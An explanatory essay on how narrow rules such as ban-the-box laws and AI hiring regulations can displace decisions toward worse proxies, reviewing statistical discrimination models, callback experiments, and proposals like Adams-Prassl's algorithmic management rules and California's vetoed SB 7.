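# When restricting one use of an algorithm pushes decisions toward worse proxies

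## How restricting one signal or tool can shift a decision elsewhere

Many job application forms in the United States ask applicants to tick a box if they have a criminal conviction. Employers can reject everyone who ticks it without reading the rest of the form. Since Hawaii acted in 1998, states and cities have passed "ban-the-box" laws, which delay when employers may ask about criminal records. Supporters wanted to help people with convictions find work. Because Black men have higher conviction rates than white men, supporters also expected the laws to narrow the racial gap in employment. Some economists feared the laws would widen the gap, because employers who cannot see criminal records might use race to guess who has one.

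Laws on artificial intelligence often restrict one input, tool or stage of a decision and leave the rest to the decision-maker. An employer that must audit its résumé-scoring program can stop using the program. An insurer that may not use credit scores can look for another variable that correlates with them. Whether such a law helps people depends on what replaces the restricted input or tool. If the replacement tends to be worse, a narrow rule on AI can hurt the people it was meant to protect, and lawmakers have a reason to write either a wider rule or none.

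### How a ban-the-box law works

The name "ban the box" is slightly misleading, because these laws delay the question about criminal records rather than abolish it. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for the laws, lists 37 states that apply them to public jobs and 15 that extend them to private employers. Since December 2021, a federal law has barred most federal agencies and contractors from asking before they make a conditional offer. According to NELP's *The Movement for Fair Chance Hiring*, the fuller versions require employers to take the question off the application form, postpone the background check, and consider individually how each applicant's record relates to the job.

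New York City has one of the stricter versions, described in the NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Frequently Asked Questions About New York City's Employment Protections* (2022). An employer with four or more employees must finish every other check and make a conditional offer before it may ask for the criminal record. An employer concerned by the record must weigh a set list of factors in writing, give the applicant a copy and generally allow five business days for a reply. It may then still withdraw the offer. According to the Cato Institute's summary, the hope is that a manager who has met the applicant will ask whether the conviction matters for this job.

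The law on these rules is still changing. New York City's commission adopted final rules under its Fair Chance Act on October 7, 2026, according to Littler's *New York City Commission on Human Rights Adopts Final Rules* (2026). Three weeks later, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had encouraged employers to assess applicants individually. State and local hiring laws still bind employers, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026).

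A *signal* is information used to predict something about a person, such as a criminal record. A *proxy* is a signal that stands in for something the decision-maker cannot see or may not use, as race does when an employer uses it to guess whether an applicant has a record. *Displacement* happens when a restricted decision moves to another signal, stage, tool, place or decision-maker. The *fallback* is whatever replaces the restricted tool or signal, which may be only a manager's hunch. A *scope test* is the wording that determines whether a law covers a tool or decision, such as New York City's four-employee threshold. In AI laws it is often a phrase like "solely automated".

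### Statistical discrimination

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging a person by the believed average of their group because individual information is missing. The idea goes back to *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972), which argued that an employer may use skin color or sex as a proxy when finding out about the individual costs too much. The employer need not be hostile to the group, unlike in the older "taste-based" account, where discrimination comes from dislike.

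Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, give the standard version of the model. An employer sees an applicant's group and a noisy score, such as a test result, and estimates the applicant's skill as a weighted average:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w that the employer puts on an applicant's own score equals the variance of skill within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in the score. When the score is precise, w is close to 1 and the group hardly matters, but when it is very noisy, w is close to 0 and the employer judges nearly everyone at the group average. If the two variances are equal, w is one half, and an applicant who scores 90 is judged to be at 80 if their group averages 70 and at 75 if it averages 60. Hiding a signal without replacing it reduces w to zero.

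In a simple hiring example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 10 people in A and 30 in B have criminal records. An employer values an applicant without a record at 90 and one with a record at 40, and interviews anyone whose expected value is at least 80. When the employer can see records, it interviews the 90 applicants in A and the 70 in B who don't have one.

Now a law hides the records, and the employer can see only group membership. The average value is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 in A and 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75 in B, so the employer interviews all of A and none of B. The ten people in A with convictions gain an interview, the 70 people in B with clean records lose theirs, and the 30 people in B with convictions still don't get one.

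If the employer lowers its bar to 70, the same law works as its supporters hoped. Both groups' averages clear the bar, so the employer interviews all 200 applicants, including 40 people with convictions who did not have that chance before. But if the employer wrongly believes that half of B have records, its estimate for B drops to 65, and at the same bar it again interviews no one from B.

| Employer's bar and belief | Interviews with records visible | Interviews with records hidden |
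|---|---|---|
| Bar of 80, correct belief | 90 from A, 70 from B | 100 from A, none from B |
| Bar of 70, correct belief | 90 from A, 70 from B | 100 from A, 100 from B |
| Bar of 70, believes half of B have records | 90 from A, 70 from B | 100 from A, none from B |

There is evidence of employers acting on a wrong belief like the one in the last row. NELP's *Ban-the-Box "Statistical Discrimination" Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions* uses data behind a field experiment by the economist Amanda Agan and the law professor Sonja Starr, in which 18.5 percent of Black men and 15.7 percent of white men had a conviction by age 22. Employers in the experiment behaved as if more than half of the young Black applicants had one. With the true rates, the group averages in the example are about 81 and 82, so even an employer with the strict bar of 80 would interview everyone. The exclusion in that case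 comes entirely from the mistaken belief, which might be corrected, whereas an employer with accurate beliefs and a high bar would go on excluding the group.

### Why theory does not settle the direction

The example leaves out the later background check that real ban-the-box laws allow. *Crime, policy, and prejudice* (Autor, 2025), a set of MIT lecture slides, includes it. In this model, the box is a cheap screen and the later check is a more expensive one. A ban removes the cheap screen, so the employer must choose between paying for checks, hiring without them, and avoiding the group.

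Suppose, with the numbers above, that the employer has one post to fill and that hiring someone from outside B is now worth 80. Since 70 percent of B have clean records, the employer has to check 1/0.7, or about 1.4, people on average to find one. If each check costs c, a clean hire from B is worth 90 − c/0.7, which is more than 80 as long as c is below 7. Below that price, the employer keeps hiring clean applicants from B but pays more to do so. Above it, the employer stops considering B. If the outside hire is worth only 70, the employer's best alternative to checking is to hire blind from B, which is worth 75, so the employer will check only if c is below 10.5. If checks are cheap, then, the ban only raises the employer's costs. If they are expensive, the ban either succeeds or backfires, depending on how good the alternative to B is.

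Autor calls the backfire "realistic — though by no means certain". He also notes that if it happens, the loss falls entirely on applicants in B without convictions, because the employer would never have hired the others, with or without the box.

The result also depends on local conditions. Doleac and Hansen (2016), in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, point out that employers can hardly avoid young Black men where they make up most of the local low-skilled workforce, or where few people apply for each opening, because there are too few other applicants.

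A law that removes a signal changes applicants' incentives to train as well as the immediate decision. In the models that Fang and Moro survey, people decide whether to train partly based on whether they expect employers to notice. A group whose scores are noisier gets less reward for training and so trains less, even if it began with the same talent. The economist Kenneth Arrow also argued that employers' low expectations of a group can discourage its members from acquiring skills, which makes the expectations come true.

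*Ban The Box?* (Patty and Penn, 2022) models workers who privately know whether becoming qualified would be easy or hard for them and decide whether to do it. The employer sees a test result and, when it is inconclusive, relies on its beliefs about the worker's group. Banning the box forces the employer to treat two groups as one. Depending on the model's parameters, the ban can help both workers and the employer, hurt both, or help either at the other's expense. With a very precise test, it helps the disadvantaged group if most of the whole population would find it easy to qualify and hurts that group if most would find it hard. The model shows that hiding information can help or backfire, but with a fixed wage and one employer, it is too stylized to estimate which outcomes are common.

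The employment findings are also mixed. Doleac and Hansen found lower employment among young Black men without college degrees after ban-the-box laws took effect. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, reproduced that estimate in one government survey and found no significant effect in another.

### Four exits from a narrow rule

A decision-maker who dislikes the result of a narrow rule can respond in four ways, three of which do not break the rule.

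The employer in the example switched to another signal. With the box gone, race, age, education, home address and gaps in work history all remain on the form or can be inferred from it. Only some of these are unlawful grounds for a decision. An employer that responds by requiring a diploma has also switched signals, but it turns away a different set of people. The harm a substitute does depends on how well it predicts what the employer cares about and on who scores badly on it.

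A decision can also move to an earlier or later stage. Ban-the-box laws are meant to move it later, which might help applicants with records. *Criminal Record Questions, Statistical Discrimination, and Equity* (Sugie, 2017) cites earlier research in which the chance to build rapport with an employer cut the effect of a record by about 15 percent. A refusal at the end of the process is also easier to see. An applicant in New York City who loses an offer over a conviction gets the reasons in writing, while one who never hears back isn't told why. Decisions at an earlier stage are harder to police, since an employer can influence who applies. The city's commission has tried to block one version of this by forbidding job advertisements to state that a background check is required.

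Some decision-makers replace the tool with an unaided person or a crude rule. A company that faces new duties for its résumé-scoring software can return the résumés to a recruiter who has a few seconds for each, or reject everyone with less than two years' experience. Employers had no easy access to criminal records until the 1990s, when the internet and cheap storage made them simple to look up. Doleac and Hansen cite several studies from that transition in which firms with access to records were more likely to hire low-skilled Black men. This is evidence that an unaided guess can be worse than the signal it replaces, at least for some groups, but it doesn't show that every recruiter is worse than every program.

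The last way to avoid a restriction is to describe or relocate the process so that the law does not cover it. The law's scope test matters most here. Where a law covers only "solely automated" decisions, a company can have an employee approve each of the program's outputs and argue that a human decided. The scope of New York City's separate law on automated hiring tools similarly depends on how much a tool contributes to the decision. A company can also pass the step to a contractor or to an office outside the jurisdiction. Careful drafting can make avoidance harder. For example, the city counts the owner and independent contractors toward the four-employee threshold in its record rules, so a small firm cannot get below it by calling its staff freelancers.

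Laws differ in how much they limit what an employer can use instead. A rule that restricts one question on a form leaves all the other signals available, but a rule against selecting by race still applies if the employer switches to race after it stops asking something else. An employer can also make several of these changes at once. For example, a firm might drop its scoring tool, have recruiters do the first sift, and leave the real screening to a background check.

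### What must be shown before displacement counts against a rule

An argument that a narrow rule backfires needs three pieces of evidence, and each can fail while the others hold.

A rule can shift only the decisions that relied on the restricted signal, and many employers never asked about criminal records on their applications. In the Agan and Starr experiment, only about 37 percent of online applications did so before ban-the-box laws took effect. A fall in hiring after a law passes might also have come from a weak labor market, so the useful comparison is between employers who had to change their applications and similar employers who did not, over the same months.

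The fallback also has to be worse than what it replaced, which requires a standard for "worse". By the employer's own valuation, hiding records with the bar at 80 produces 80 mistakes among 200 applicants: 70 people without convictions are turned away and 10 people with convictions are let through. With the bar at 70, it produces 40 mistakes, all of them interviews given to people with convictions. A supporter of the law would say those interviews are its purpose. The employer's valuation may also be wrong. Research that Sugie reviews suggests that after roughly six to seven years without a new offense, a person's risk of offending looks much like that of people with no record, though she warns that those estimates come from younger people and earlier eras. If the employer still assigns 40 to a ten-year-old conviction, the visible record was already a poor signal.

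Finally, the loss has to outweigh the gain. Following a review by the economist Steven Raphael, Patty and Penn consider how much people with records gain from the suppression, how much people without them lose, and how many of each are in the group. In the example at the bar of 80, ten people gain and 70 lose, so a defender of the law would have to value each gain at seven times each loss. That ratio is high, but not absurd if the ten had been rejected for every job they applied for and the 70 had other offers. Sugie thinks the losses to Black applicants without records might outweigh the gains to those with them, and calls the actual effect on different workers "a complex empirical question". Measuring interviews alone won't answer it, because some applicants who get interviews then fail a background check.

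Some critics reject the case against ban-the-box laws altogether. Zatz, a law professor, argues in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part I* that it blames the wrong party, uses the wrong definition of racial equality and ignores cumulative effects, even if the social science is right. Sugie finds something "deeply fatalistic" in retreating from the laws because some employers respond with racial discrimination, which is illegal whether or not it is statistically rational. Both would rather enforce discrimination law. NELP adds that employers have no need to guess about an applicant's criminal record because it becomes available to them later.

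They are right that the employer is responsible for the discrimination. But the remedy they prefer amounts to a second rule, on race, that has to work alongside the rule on the box. A rejected applicant who never got a call will struggle to prove why, and until someone proves it, the 70 people in the example go without interviews. NBER's *Does 'Ban the Box' Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?* (2016) reports that Doleac and Hansen would instead address the employer's underlying worry, either by giving employers more information about applicants with records or by making those applicants readier for work.

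## Three views on what displacement means for AI rules

Giving employers more information, as Doleac and Hansen propose, is one of three general responses to displacement. People who favor it would leave the signal or the algorithm in place and check how decision-makers use it. Others conclude from the same evidence that the rule was too narrow and would write one that covers the whole decision. A third group would keep narrow rules, either because they doubt that displacement is common or because they think some uses of information are wrong whatever replaces them. Much of this debate concerns job application forms and bail hearings, and not all of it applies to software.

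### Keep the information and audit the algorithm

The economist Jennifer Doleac called for the repeal of ban-the-box laws in *“Ban the Box” Does More Harm Than Good* (2016), an op-ed for the Brookings Institution. On average, she writes, people with records are more likely than others to have behaved violently or dishonestly and to do so again, and police rearrest about two-thirds of released prisoners within three years. She argues that employers can't tell from an application form whether someone is honest and will keep showing up, so they judge applicants by visible facts that tend to go with those qualities, just as they prefer college graduates because a degree suggests diligence.

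A ban on the criminal-record question does not change that motive, and employers might turn to race instead because incarceration rates differ by race. Doleac reports that a Black man born in 2001 has a 32 percent chance of serving time in prison during his life, compared with 17 percent for a Hispanic man and 6 percent for a white man. Most of the men whom employers then avoid have no record.

Those figures overstate how much race reveals about whether a young applicant has a criminal record. They are lifetime chances, so they count a man who will go to prison at 40 even though he may have a clean record at 22. But Doleac's argument only requires that employers believe the racial gap is large, as those in Agan and Starr's experiment seemed to.

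Doleac's case depends most on the premise that employers choose applicants by race even though it is illegal. If the law did stop them, hiding records until the end of the process would do little harm to applicants without convictions. Her call for repeal therefore assumes that discrimination law will keep failing. Her later book, *The Science of Second Chances*, argues that the criminal justice system should lean toward leniency, but according to Vital City's *Evidence Over Intuition*, she still thinks ban-the-box laws backfired.

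Maurice Emsellem and Beth Avery replied for NELP in *Racial Profiling in Hiring* (2016). They point out that asking about criminal records on the application form discourages people with records from applying. Experiments that send out fictitious applications can't measure this effect, because no real person is deciding whether to apply. Emsellem and Avery also distrust the background-check industry, with reason. In *Regulating AI at Work*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) notes that the contractors who search criminal-record databases for employers often make errors, such as matching an applicant to another person's record, and that hardly anyone reviews their reports by hand. Employers have reason to give such unreliable reports less weight, so repeal would reduce their reliance on race without ending it.

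Another argument for keeping an algorithm is that its discrimination can be easier to prove than a person's. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), describe the regulation of discrimination as a problem of attribution, in which someone has to work out which part of a decision produced the disparity. This is hard with recruiters, who may not know their own reasons or may give more acceptable ones when asked. With a scoring program, people chose the outcome it predicts, the facts it may consider and the past cases it learned from, and an investigator can question each choice. For example, a program that learned to predict supervisors' ratings may have absorbed the supervisors' prejudices, and the investigator can see that the employer chose ratings over sales figures. The investigator can also change one field in an application and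 run the program again. Researchers can test recruiters by sending them paired applications, as Agan and Starr did, but that reveals a pattern across many employers and rarely explains what happened to one applicant.

Kleinberg and his co-authors call it "naïve – even dangerous" to treat "algorithmic" as a synonym for "objective", and they regard rules for the people who build algorithms as a critical part of any regulation. Their argument depends on the law making employers and vendors keep the training data and hand it over. Otherwise, a vendor's program may be harder to question than a recruiter, who can at least testify.

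An audit duty that applies only to software also has the weakness of a ban-the-box law, because employers can avoid it by going back to recruiters, whom nobody audits. Auditing therefore keeps the better tool in use only if the software is worth more to the employer than the audit costs, or if the law requires audits of recruiters too.

In criminal justice, the alternative to the algorithm is a judge or a police officer. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the law professor Sandra Mayson (2019) considers programs that estimate a person's risk of committing a crime. Critics have asked courts to exclude inputs that correlate with race, to adjust the scores so that they come out equal across races, or to stop using algorithms. Mayson thinks all three proposals miss the source of the problem, which is that prediction mirrors the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the data, any accurate prediction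 of arrest will be higher for Black people. A judge who predicts from experience draws on the same history, so she argues that going back to judges would "discard the precise mirror for the cloudy one".

That conclusion requires judges' predictions to be at least as unequal as the program's. Mayson says there is "every reason to expect" this but does not measure it, and researchers have since had to test it court by court. Judges' predictions could reduce a disparity as well as hide it.

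Mayson rejects rules on inputs and bans on the tool, but she accepts a rule on how the state may use a prediction, whether a judge or a program makes it. If no data fairly represent who commits serious crime, she argues, nobody has a basis for predicting it, and a court may not predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to count. A risk that no one can measure without racial distortion cannot justify state coercion. If the data are fair, officials should respond to high risk with support where possible. The same score might then be acceptable for deciding who gets help but not who stays in jail.

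Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, objects to the whole effort to make such programs fair. He argues that a "fair" algorithm can reinforce discrimination and that the study of algorithmic fairness narrows what people see as a question of justice. A debate about whether a bail formula errs equally often for Black and white defendants can easily leave out whether courts should detain anyone based on a forecast. Mayson might agree with much of this, since she wants to change how courts respond to risk, but it is a more serious objection to the view that auditing an algorithm is enough.

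Comparing only the error rates of a program and a recruiter also ignores the program's scale. The Computing Community Consortium, an American computing research body, points out in *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) that errors that were once idiosyncratic become systematic when one program handles thousands of cases. Suppose a qualified woman applies to five firms, and at each firm a recruiter has a 50 percent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the recruiters err independently, all five reject her about 3 percent of the time. If the firms instead use the same program, which wrongly rejects half of qualified applicants and always gives the same verdict on the same résumé, all five reject her 50 percent of the time, even though the average error rate is the same. Real recruiters share prejudices, so their errors are not independent and the true contrast is smaller.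 Still, a program that is somewhat more accurate than a recruiter could leave more qualified applicants rejected by every firm.

### Cover the whole decision

An employer who can't see criminal records and uses race instead has broken a different rule. Agan and Starr suggested pairing ban-the-box laws with stronger enforcement of discrimination law, and Zatz reached the same conclusion. In a passage that Emsellem and Avery quote, he writes that "the first best solution would be to suppress both forms of discrimination". On this view, evidence of displacement shows that the rule on race was weak and gives little reason to reject the rule on records.

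The United States already has a rule on race. Victoria Lipnic, a Republican appointee to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), testified in 2012 that an employer who uses race as a proxy for criminal history is "patently violating federal civil rights law", and said she would use the agency's full force against any who did. Emsellem and Avery think such enforcement works because employers respond to costs, and they cite research in which targeted enforcement reduced discrimination. But their plan also relied heavily on the EEOC's 2012 guidance on criminal records, which the commission withdrew in October 2026. The civil rights statute still stands, but the plan looks weaker than it did when they wrote it.

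For AI at work, the most developed plan of this type comes from Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, and his colleagues. Adams-Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating algorithmic management*, address the use of software for the full range of an employer's functions, from hiring workers to firing them. They would involve people at four points:

- in the loop, by banning fully automated dismissals
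- after the loop, through a right to a meaningful review of a decision
- before the loop, by informing and consulting workers about a system
- above the loop, through regular assessments of its effects

Adams-Prassl's 2026 policy brief turns this into eight options and surveys the gaps in European law. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through digital platforms, so a delivery app's courier has rights that a supermarket's warehouse worker lacks, even if similar software manages both. The EU AI Act may miss some systems because they fall outside its definition of AI. Data protection law deals poorly with anonymous data and with inferences about a person. Restricting one use of an algorithm could push decisions into any of these gaps.

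The brief's definition of algorithmic management is meant to close these gaps. It covers collecting any information to organize, monitor or evaluate work, whether or not the information identifies anyone, and using that information to "support, augment or fully automate" decisions about working conditions. An employer therefore can't escape the rules by switching to another kind of data, replacing machine learning with simpler rule-based software, or having a manager approve what the software recommends. Adams-Prassl has some support from the courts on this last point. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's top court treated a decision as automated even though a person made it, because that person drew strongly on an automated score. The brief would also require employers to name any outside supplier of a system, which makes it harder to hide a decision with a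 contractor.

Adams-Prassl also addresses the problem of proof that weakens Zatz's proposal. He accepts that discrimination law acts only after the harm and that claimants struggle to find evidence, so he would give more people access to it. Workers could demand a written explanation of a decision and have it corrected if the facts were wrong. Their representatives could obtain the data behind decisions in machine-readable form, with the workers' consent, and could sue on behalf of a group. A union with several hundred scores can look for a pattern that a rejected worker can't find from a single score.

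Most of the brief's protections, however, would not cover decisions a supervisor makes without an algorithm. Someone whose supervisor dismissed them after consulting a score would have the right to an explanation, a review and a correction. If the supervisor relied on a hunch, the brief would add little, so the employer has a reason to prefer the hunch. Discrimination law does not have this gap because, as Adams-Prassl wrote for the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research group, it applies whether a human or an automated system discriminates. The gap is smaller in much of Europe, where employers have to justify a dismissal however they reached the decision. In the United States, most employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so a copy of the European plan would leave more room for displacement.

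Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center has made a similar case in the United States for rules that cover employers' data collection and monitoring as well as their algorithms. Even supporters of wide rules accept that drafting details matter. In comments on the draft Platform Work Directive, Abraha and Adams-Prassl recommended moving a prohibition on putting undue pressure on workers to a different article because its original position left a loophole.

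The main objection to rules that cover everything is that they burden harmless tools. Adams-Prassl wants employers to disclose their systems without overloading workers, yet his list of what a notice could include has eleven items, among them all the inputs and their weightings. He would also stop employers from relying on consent or on their own "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for such systems. A firm that wanted software to plan its delivery routes would then have to show that the software was strictly necessary for the employment contract or met one of two other narrow grounds, which is a demanding test for such a tool.

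Adams-Prassl's own example of good practice shows the difficulty. BT Group, a British telecommunications company, designed a program for assigning repair jobs with input from the workers whose days it would organize. The program cut costs and still let workers have a say in their schedules. Under the eight options, BT would face the same annual assessment as a firm that uses software to pick whom to dismiss. Adams-Prassl could answer that the extra cost would be small because BT had already done most of the work an assessment requires. That is plausible for a large company that consulted its workers, but less so for a small one that bought its scheduling software ready-made.

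Workers might also lose if broad rules pushed firms back to human managers. Researchers writing in Tech Policy Press report that some gig workers preferred their automated workplaces to earlier jobs under human managers. These workers liked the clarity and flexibility, at least in the short term, although they had many of the same complaints as other gig workers. This gives lawmakers a reason to ask workers which parts of the software they want to keep, as BT did. The finding doesn't show that workers would object to getting an explanation when the software cuts them off.

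### Keep narrow rules

The simplest defense of narrow rules is that they push few decisions toward other proxies. Emsellem and Avery dispute that ban-the-box laws caused the losses Doleac reports, and the disagreement is about the data. Displacement is also likely to be small in some settings, because an employer gains from a substitute signal only if it predicts something. Employers who knew the true conviction rates in Agan and Starr's data, for example, would have little reason to use race instead.

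A rule can also change what employers want. Doleac assumes that employers' reluctance to hire people with records stays the same after the question is removed. Emsellem and Avery say the campaign has changed employers' attitudes and made other reforms easier to pass. If they are right, a narrow rule may do more good over ten years than a study of its first two years would find. The claim is hard to test, though, because places where attitudes were already changing are more likely to pass the laws.

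NELP also argues on principle that some uses of information are wrong however well they predict. Men and women use health care differently, but American law forbids health insurers to set premiums by gender. Employers might lose money when employees become pregnant, but the law forbids them to avoid hiring women for that reason. Lawmakers prohibited both practices knowing that the predictions behind them could be accurate.

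Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of men and women, and care costs an average of $4,000 a year for the men and $6,000 for the women. If it may not price by gender, it charges everyone $5,000, so men pay $1,000 more than their average cost and women pay $1,000 less. The price now predicts each group's costs less accurately. Lawmakers who think women should not pay more for being women would consider that a success. Displacement would concern them only if the insurer restored the old prices another way, for example by charging separately for maternity care.

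For people who object to a use on principle, the test for displacement is therefore whether the same wrong has returned in another form, not whether the new decision is less accurate than the old one. Several of Adams-Prassl's proposed prohibitions pass this test easily. He would ban employers from monitoring workers in bathrooms and from listening to their conversations with worker representatives. An employer who loses those recordings may hire a stricter supervisor whom workers dislike, but the ban still ends the recording.

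The effect of other prohibitions depends on whether the law names a tool or a purpose. According to Adams-Prassl, the EU AI Act bans the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in the workplace. The ban doesn't cover a manager who marks down an employee for looking sullen. It solves the problem if the wrong is a machine measuring people's faces all day, but leaves most of it in place if the wrong is judging workers by their moods. Adams-Prassl's own proposal on union organizing names a purpose. Employers could not collect or process any data, personal or anonymous, to predict whether workers will exercise their legal rights. An employer who stopped scanning messages and began counting who sat together at lunch to make that prediction would still break the rule.

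The argument from principle does not fit ban-the-box laws well, because they only delay the question about criminal records. A legislature that thought using those records was wrong in itself would have forbidden it. These legislatures instead predicted that asking later would lead to fairer decisions, and bad results count against that prediction. NELP also says that society must not choose second chances over racial equality. But wherever the laws do backfire, lawmakers are making that choice until someone enforces the ban on racial discrimination.

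Narrow rules also have the practical defense that broad ones catch harmless tools. California's Senate Bill 7 (SB 7) tested this in 2025. It would have required employers to tell workers before using an automated system to make decisions about their employment. Employers could not have relied solely on such a system to discipline workers, dismiss them or deactivate their gig-platform accounts, and workers could have asked for the data behind such decisions. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, which passed the Senate 28 to 9 and the Assembly 45 to 17, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025).

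Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. In his message, which appears in the California State Senate's *Floor Session Agenda*, he accepts that unregulated systems can harm workers but makes three objections. First, the duty to notify would apply to "any business using even the most innocuous tools" without addressing misuse. Second, limiting the use of customer ratings as the main input would remove a way to reward good employees, and lawmakers could instead address the specific cases where ratings are unfair. Third, forthcoming state privacy regulations would cover part of the problem, so lawmakers should first see how well they work.

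Newsom doesn't mention displacement, but his point about ratings resembles Doleac's about records. If an employer may not rely mainly on customer ratings, a manager's opinion may decide who gets the bonus, and an employee liked by customers but not by the manager would lose out. The reply is that customers can be prejudiced too, and an employer who pays by ratings may bring their prejudices into wages, where workers will find them hard to prove.

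The bill's opponents also objected to its breadth. CalChamber (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce, and a coalition of other organizations wrote to Newsom that SB 7 covered employers of every size and "even low-risk applications". State Senator Choi (2025), in a *Veto Request*, complained that it also applied to decisions in which a human took part. Yet a drafter who wants to prevent displacement would include those decisions on purpose, so that employers couldn't avoid the rule by having a manager rubber-stamp the algorithm's output. Adams-Prassl sees this coverage as the part that makes the rule hard to avoid.

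After the veto, CalChamber asked for a "thoughtful, targeted approach". Targeted rules are easier to enforce, because an inspector can more readily check whether a firm used a forbidden input than whether its results are fair. But a legislature can only target misuse that it knows about, and Adams-Prassl observes that workers know little about what information employers collect or how managers use it. The notification duty that Newsom called unfocused would have given workers, and eventually lawmakers, one way to find out.

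Newsom's objection is also mainly about the range of decisions a rule covers, while the displacement argument is about the range of methods. A law could cover dismissals whether a program, a checklist or a supervisor chose the person, and leave out shift schedules and delivery routes. Employers could not avoid such a law by changing their method. SB 7's notification duty instead covered many kinds of employment decision, but only if an automated system made them. An employer who can't easily dismiss a worker can still cut the worker's hours until they quit. Even so, a law limited to dismissals could meet much of Newsom's complaint without letting employers escape by switching tools.

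### Where the views part

Apart from the argument of principle, the three positions differ mostly over facts, and a small calculation shows how the facts fit together. Suppose employers use a program that wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 qualified applicants. A new law requires an audit, and an audited program wrongly rejects only 10. Some employers drop the program to avoid the audit, and their recruiters wrongly reject 35. If a share *d* of employers drops the program, the average number of wrongful rejections is

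35*d* + 10(1 − *d*)

This average is below the original 20 as long as *d* is less than 40 percent. It falls to 12.5 if one employer in ten switches, but rises to 25 if six in ten do, in which case the law has hurt the people it was meant to help.

People who defend narrow rules because few decisions move are claiming that *d* is small. Doleac's argument, applied to this case, is that many employers will switch to something much worse. Mayson's cloudy mirror claim is only about the fallback. If recruiters wrongly rejected 20 applicants, as the old program did, the law could not raise the average number of wrong rejections, however many employers switched. If they wrongly rejected 60, the law would do harm once a fifth of employers had dropped the program.

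Zatz and Adams-Prassl would try to lower the recruiters' number. If a wider law, or better enforcement of the existing one, brought it down from 35 to 25, the audit rule would help until two-thirds of employers had switched. The case for covering the whole decision therefore depends on whether a legislature will pass a wide rule and whether anyone can enforce it against a person who leaves no record of their reasons, rather than on how often decisions move today. SB 7 won comfortable majorities in both houses but did not become law. And if a law covers recruiters but no agency examines what they do, they will probably keep rejecting 35.

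## What ban-the-box laws did to hiring

An experiment with job applications found that ban-the-box laws opened a large racial gap in who hears back from employers. Studies of the laws' effect on employment disagree, and the largest job losses reported probably overstate the harm.

### An experiment with fictitious applicants

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City. Some went out in the weeks or months before each place's law took effect in 2015, and the rest afterwards. The jobs were entry-level and at chains, mostly restaurants and shops, which nearly always have applicants fill in a form.

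A store could receive four applications, one pair before the law and one pair after. Each pair consisted of a man with a distinctively Black name and a man with a distinctively white name, with otherwise similar details. Agan and Starr gave a random half of the men a felony conviction for a minor crime such as shoplifting or drug possession. They also randomly varied whether applicants had a year-long gap between jobs and whether they had a GED, a certificate that Americans can earn by exam instead of finishing high school. An employer might read either as a hint of a criminal record. A callback meant that the employer phoned or emailed within eight weeks to ask the applicant to get in touch or come for an interview.

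Before the laws, employers that asked about records were 63 percent more likely to call back an applicant without one. *The Effect of Criminal Records on Access to Employment* (Agan and Starr 2017) analyzes the 2,655 applications behind that figure. Drug and property convictions reduced callbacks equally. Restaurants called back 14.1 percent of applicants without a record and 6.9 percent of those with one, while the gap at shops was smaller. Race made little difference when these employers could see the record. They called back 14.0 percent of white applicants and 13.1 percent of Black applicants with clean records, and 8.3 percent of white applicants and 8.6 percent of Black applicants with convictions.

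At the employers that removed the box, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43 percent more after them. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), a draft of the study, put the later gap at 45 percent and gave each group's callback rates at the stores that removed the box.

| Applicant | Callbacks before the law | Callbacks after the law | Change in points | Change minus the 1.3-point rise at other stores |
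|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 13.8% | 15.0% | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| White, with a record | 8.8% | 15.0% | +6.2 | +4.9 |
| Black, no record | 12.7% | 11.0% | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| Black, with a record | 8.4% | 11.0% | +2.6 | +1.3 |

The last column matters because employers hire more in some months than in others, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Agan and Starr therefore use difference-in-differences, which takes the change among the people or firms that a law affects and subtracts the change over the same months among similar ones that it does not affect. Their comparison group is the stores that never had a box. The callback rate at those stores rose by 1.3 percentage points between the two waves of applications, so that much of the rise at the other stores probably had a cause other than the law.

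The same method can estimate the law's effect on the racial gap. At stores that removed the box, white applicants' lead over Black applicants grew from 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points, a rise of 3.2. At stores that never had the box, the lead shrank by about half a point, so the estimated effect of the law is 3.7 points. The draft's figure of 45 percent comes from a stricter version of this comparison, limited to stores that received all four applications. The raw rates in the table give 36 percent.

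The method assumes that, without the law, the racial gap would have changed in the same way at both kinds of store. Agan and Starr had no earlier data to check this, but it is plausible because a chain's headquarters usually decides what goes on the form, while a local manager decides whom to call. The estimate is not very precise. If the laws had no effect, chance alone would produce a change this large about one time in 25, and some reasonable variations on the calculation give slightly weaker results. The finding is more convincing because the same pattern appears before the laws. Employers without a box then called back 12.5 percent of white and 9.4 percent of Black applicants, while employers with one called back 11.1 and 10.9 percent.

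### What employers seem to have assumed

White men with convictions gained most from the laws, and Black men without convictions lost most. Agan and Starr think employers who could no longer see criminal records assumed that Black applicants had them and white applicants did not.

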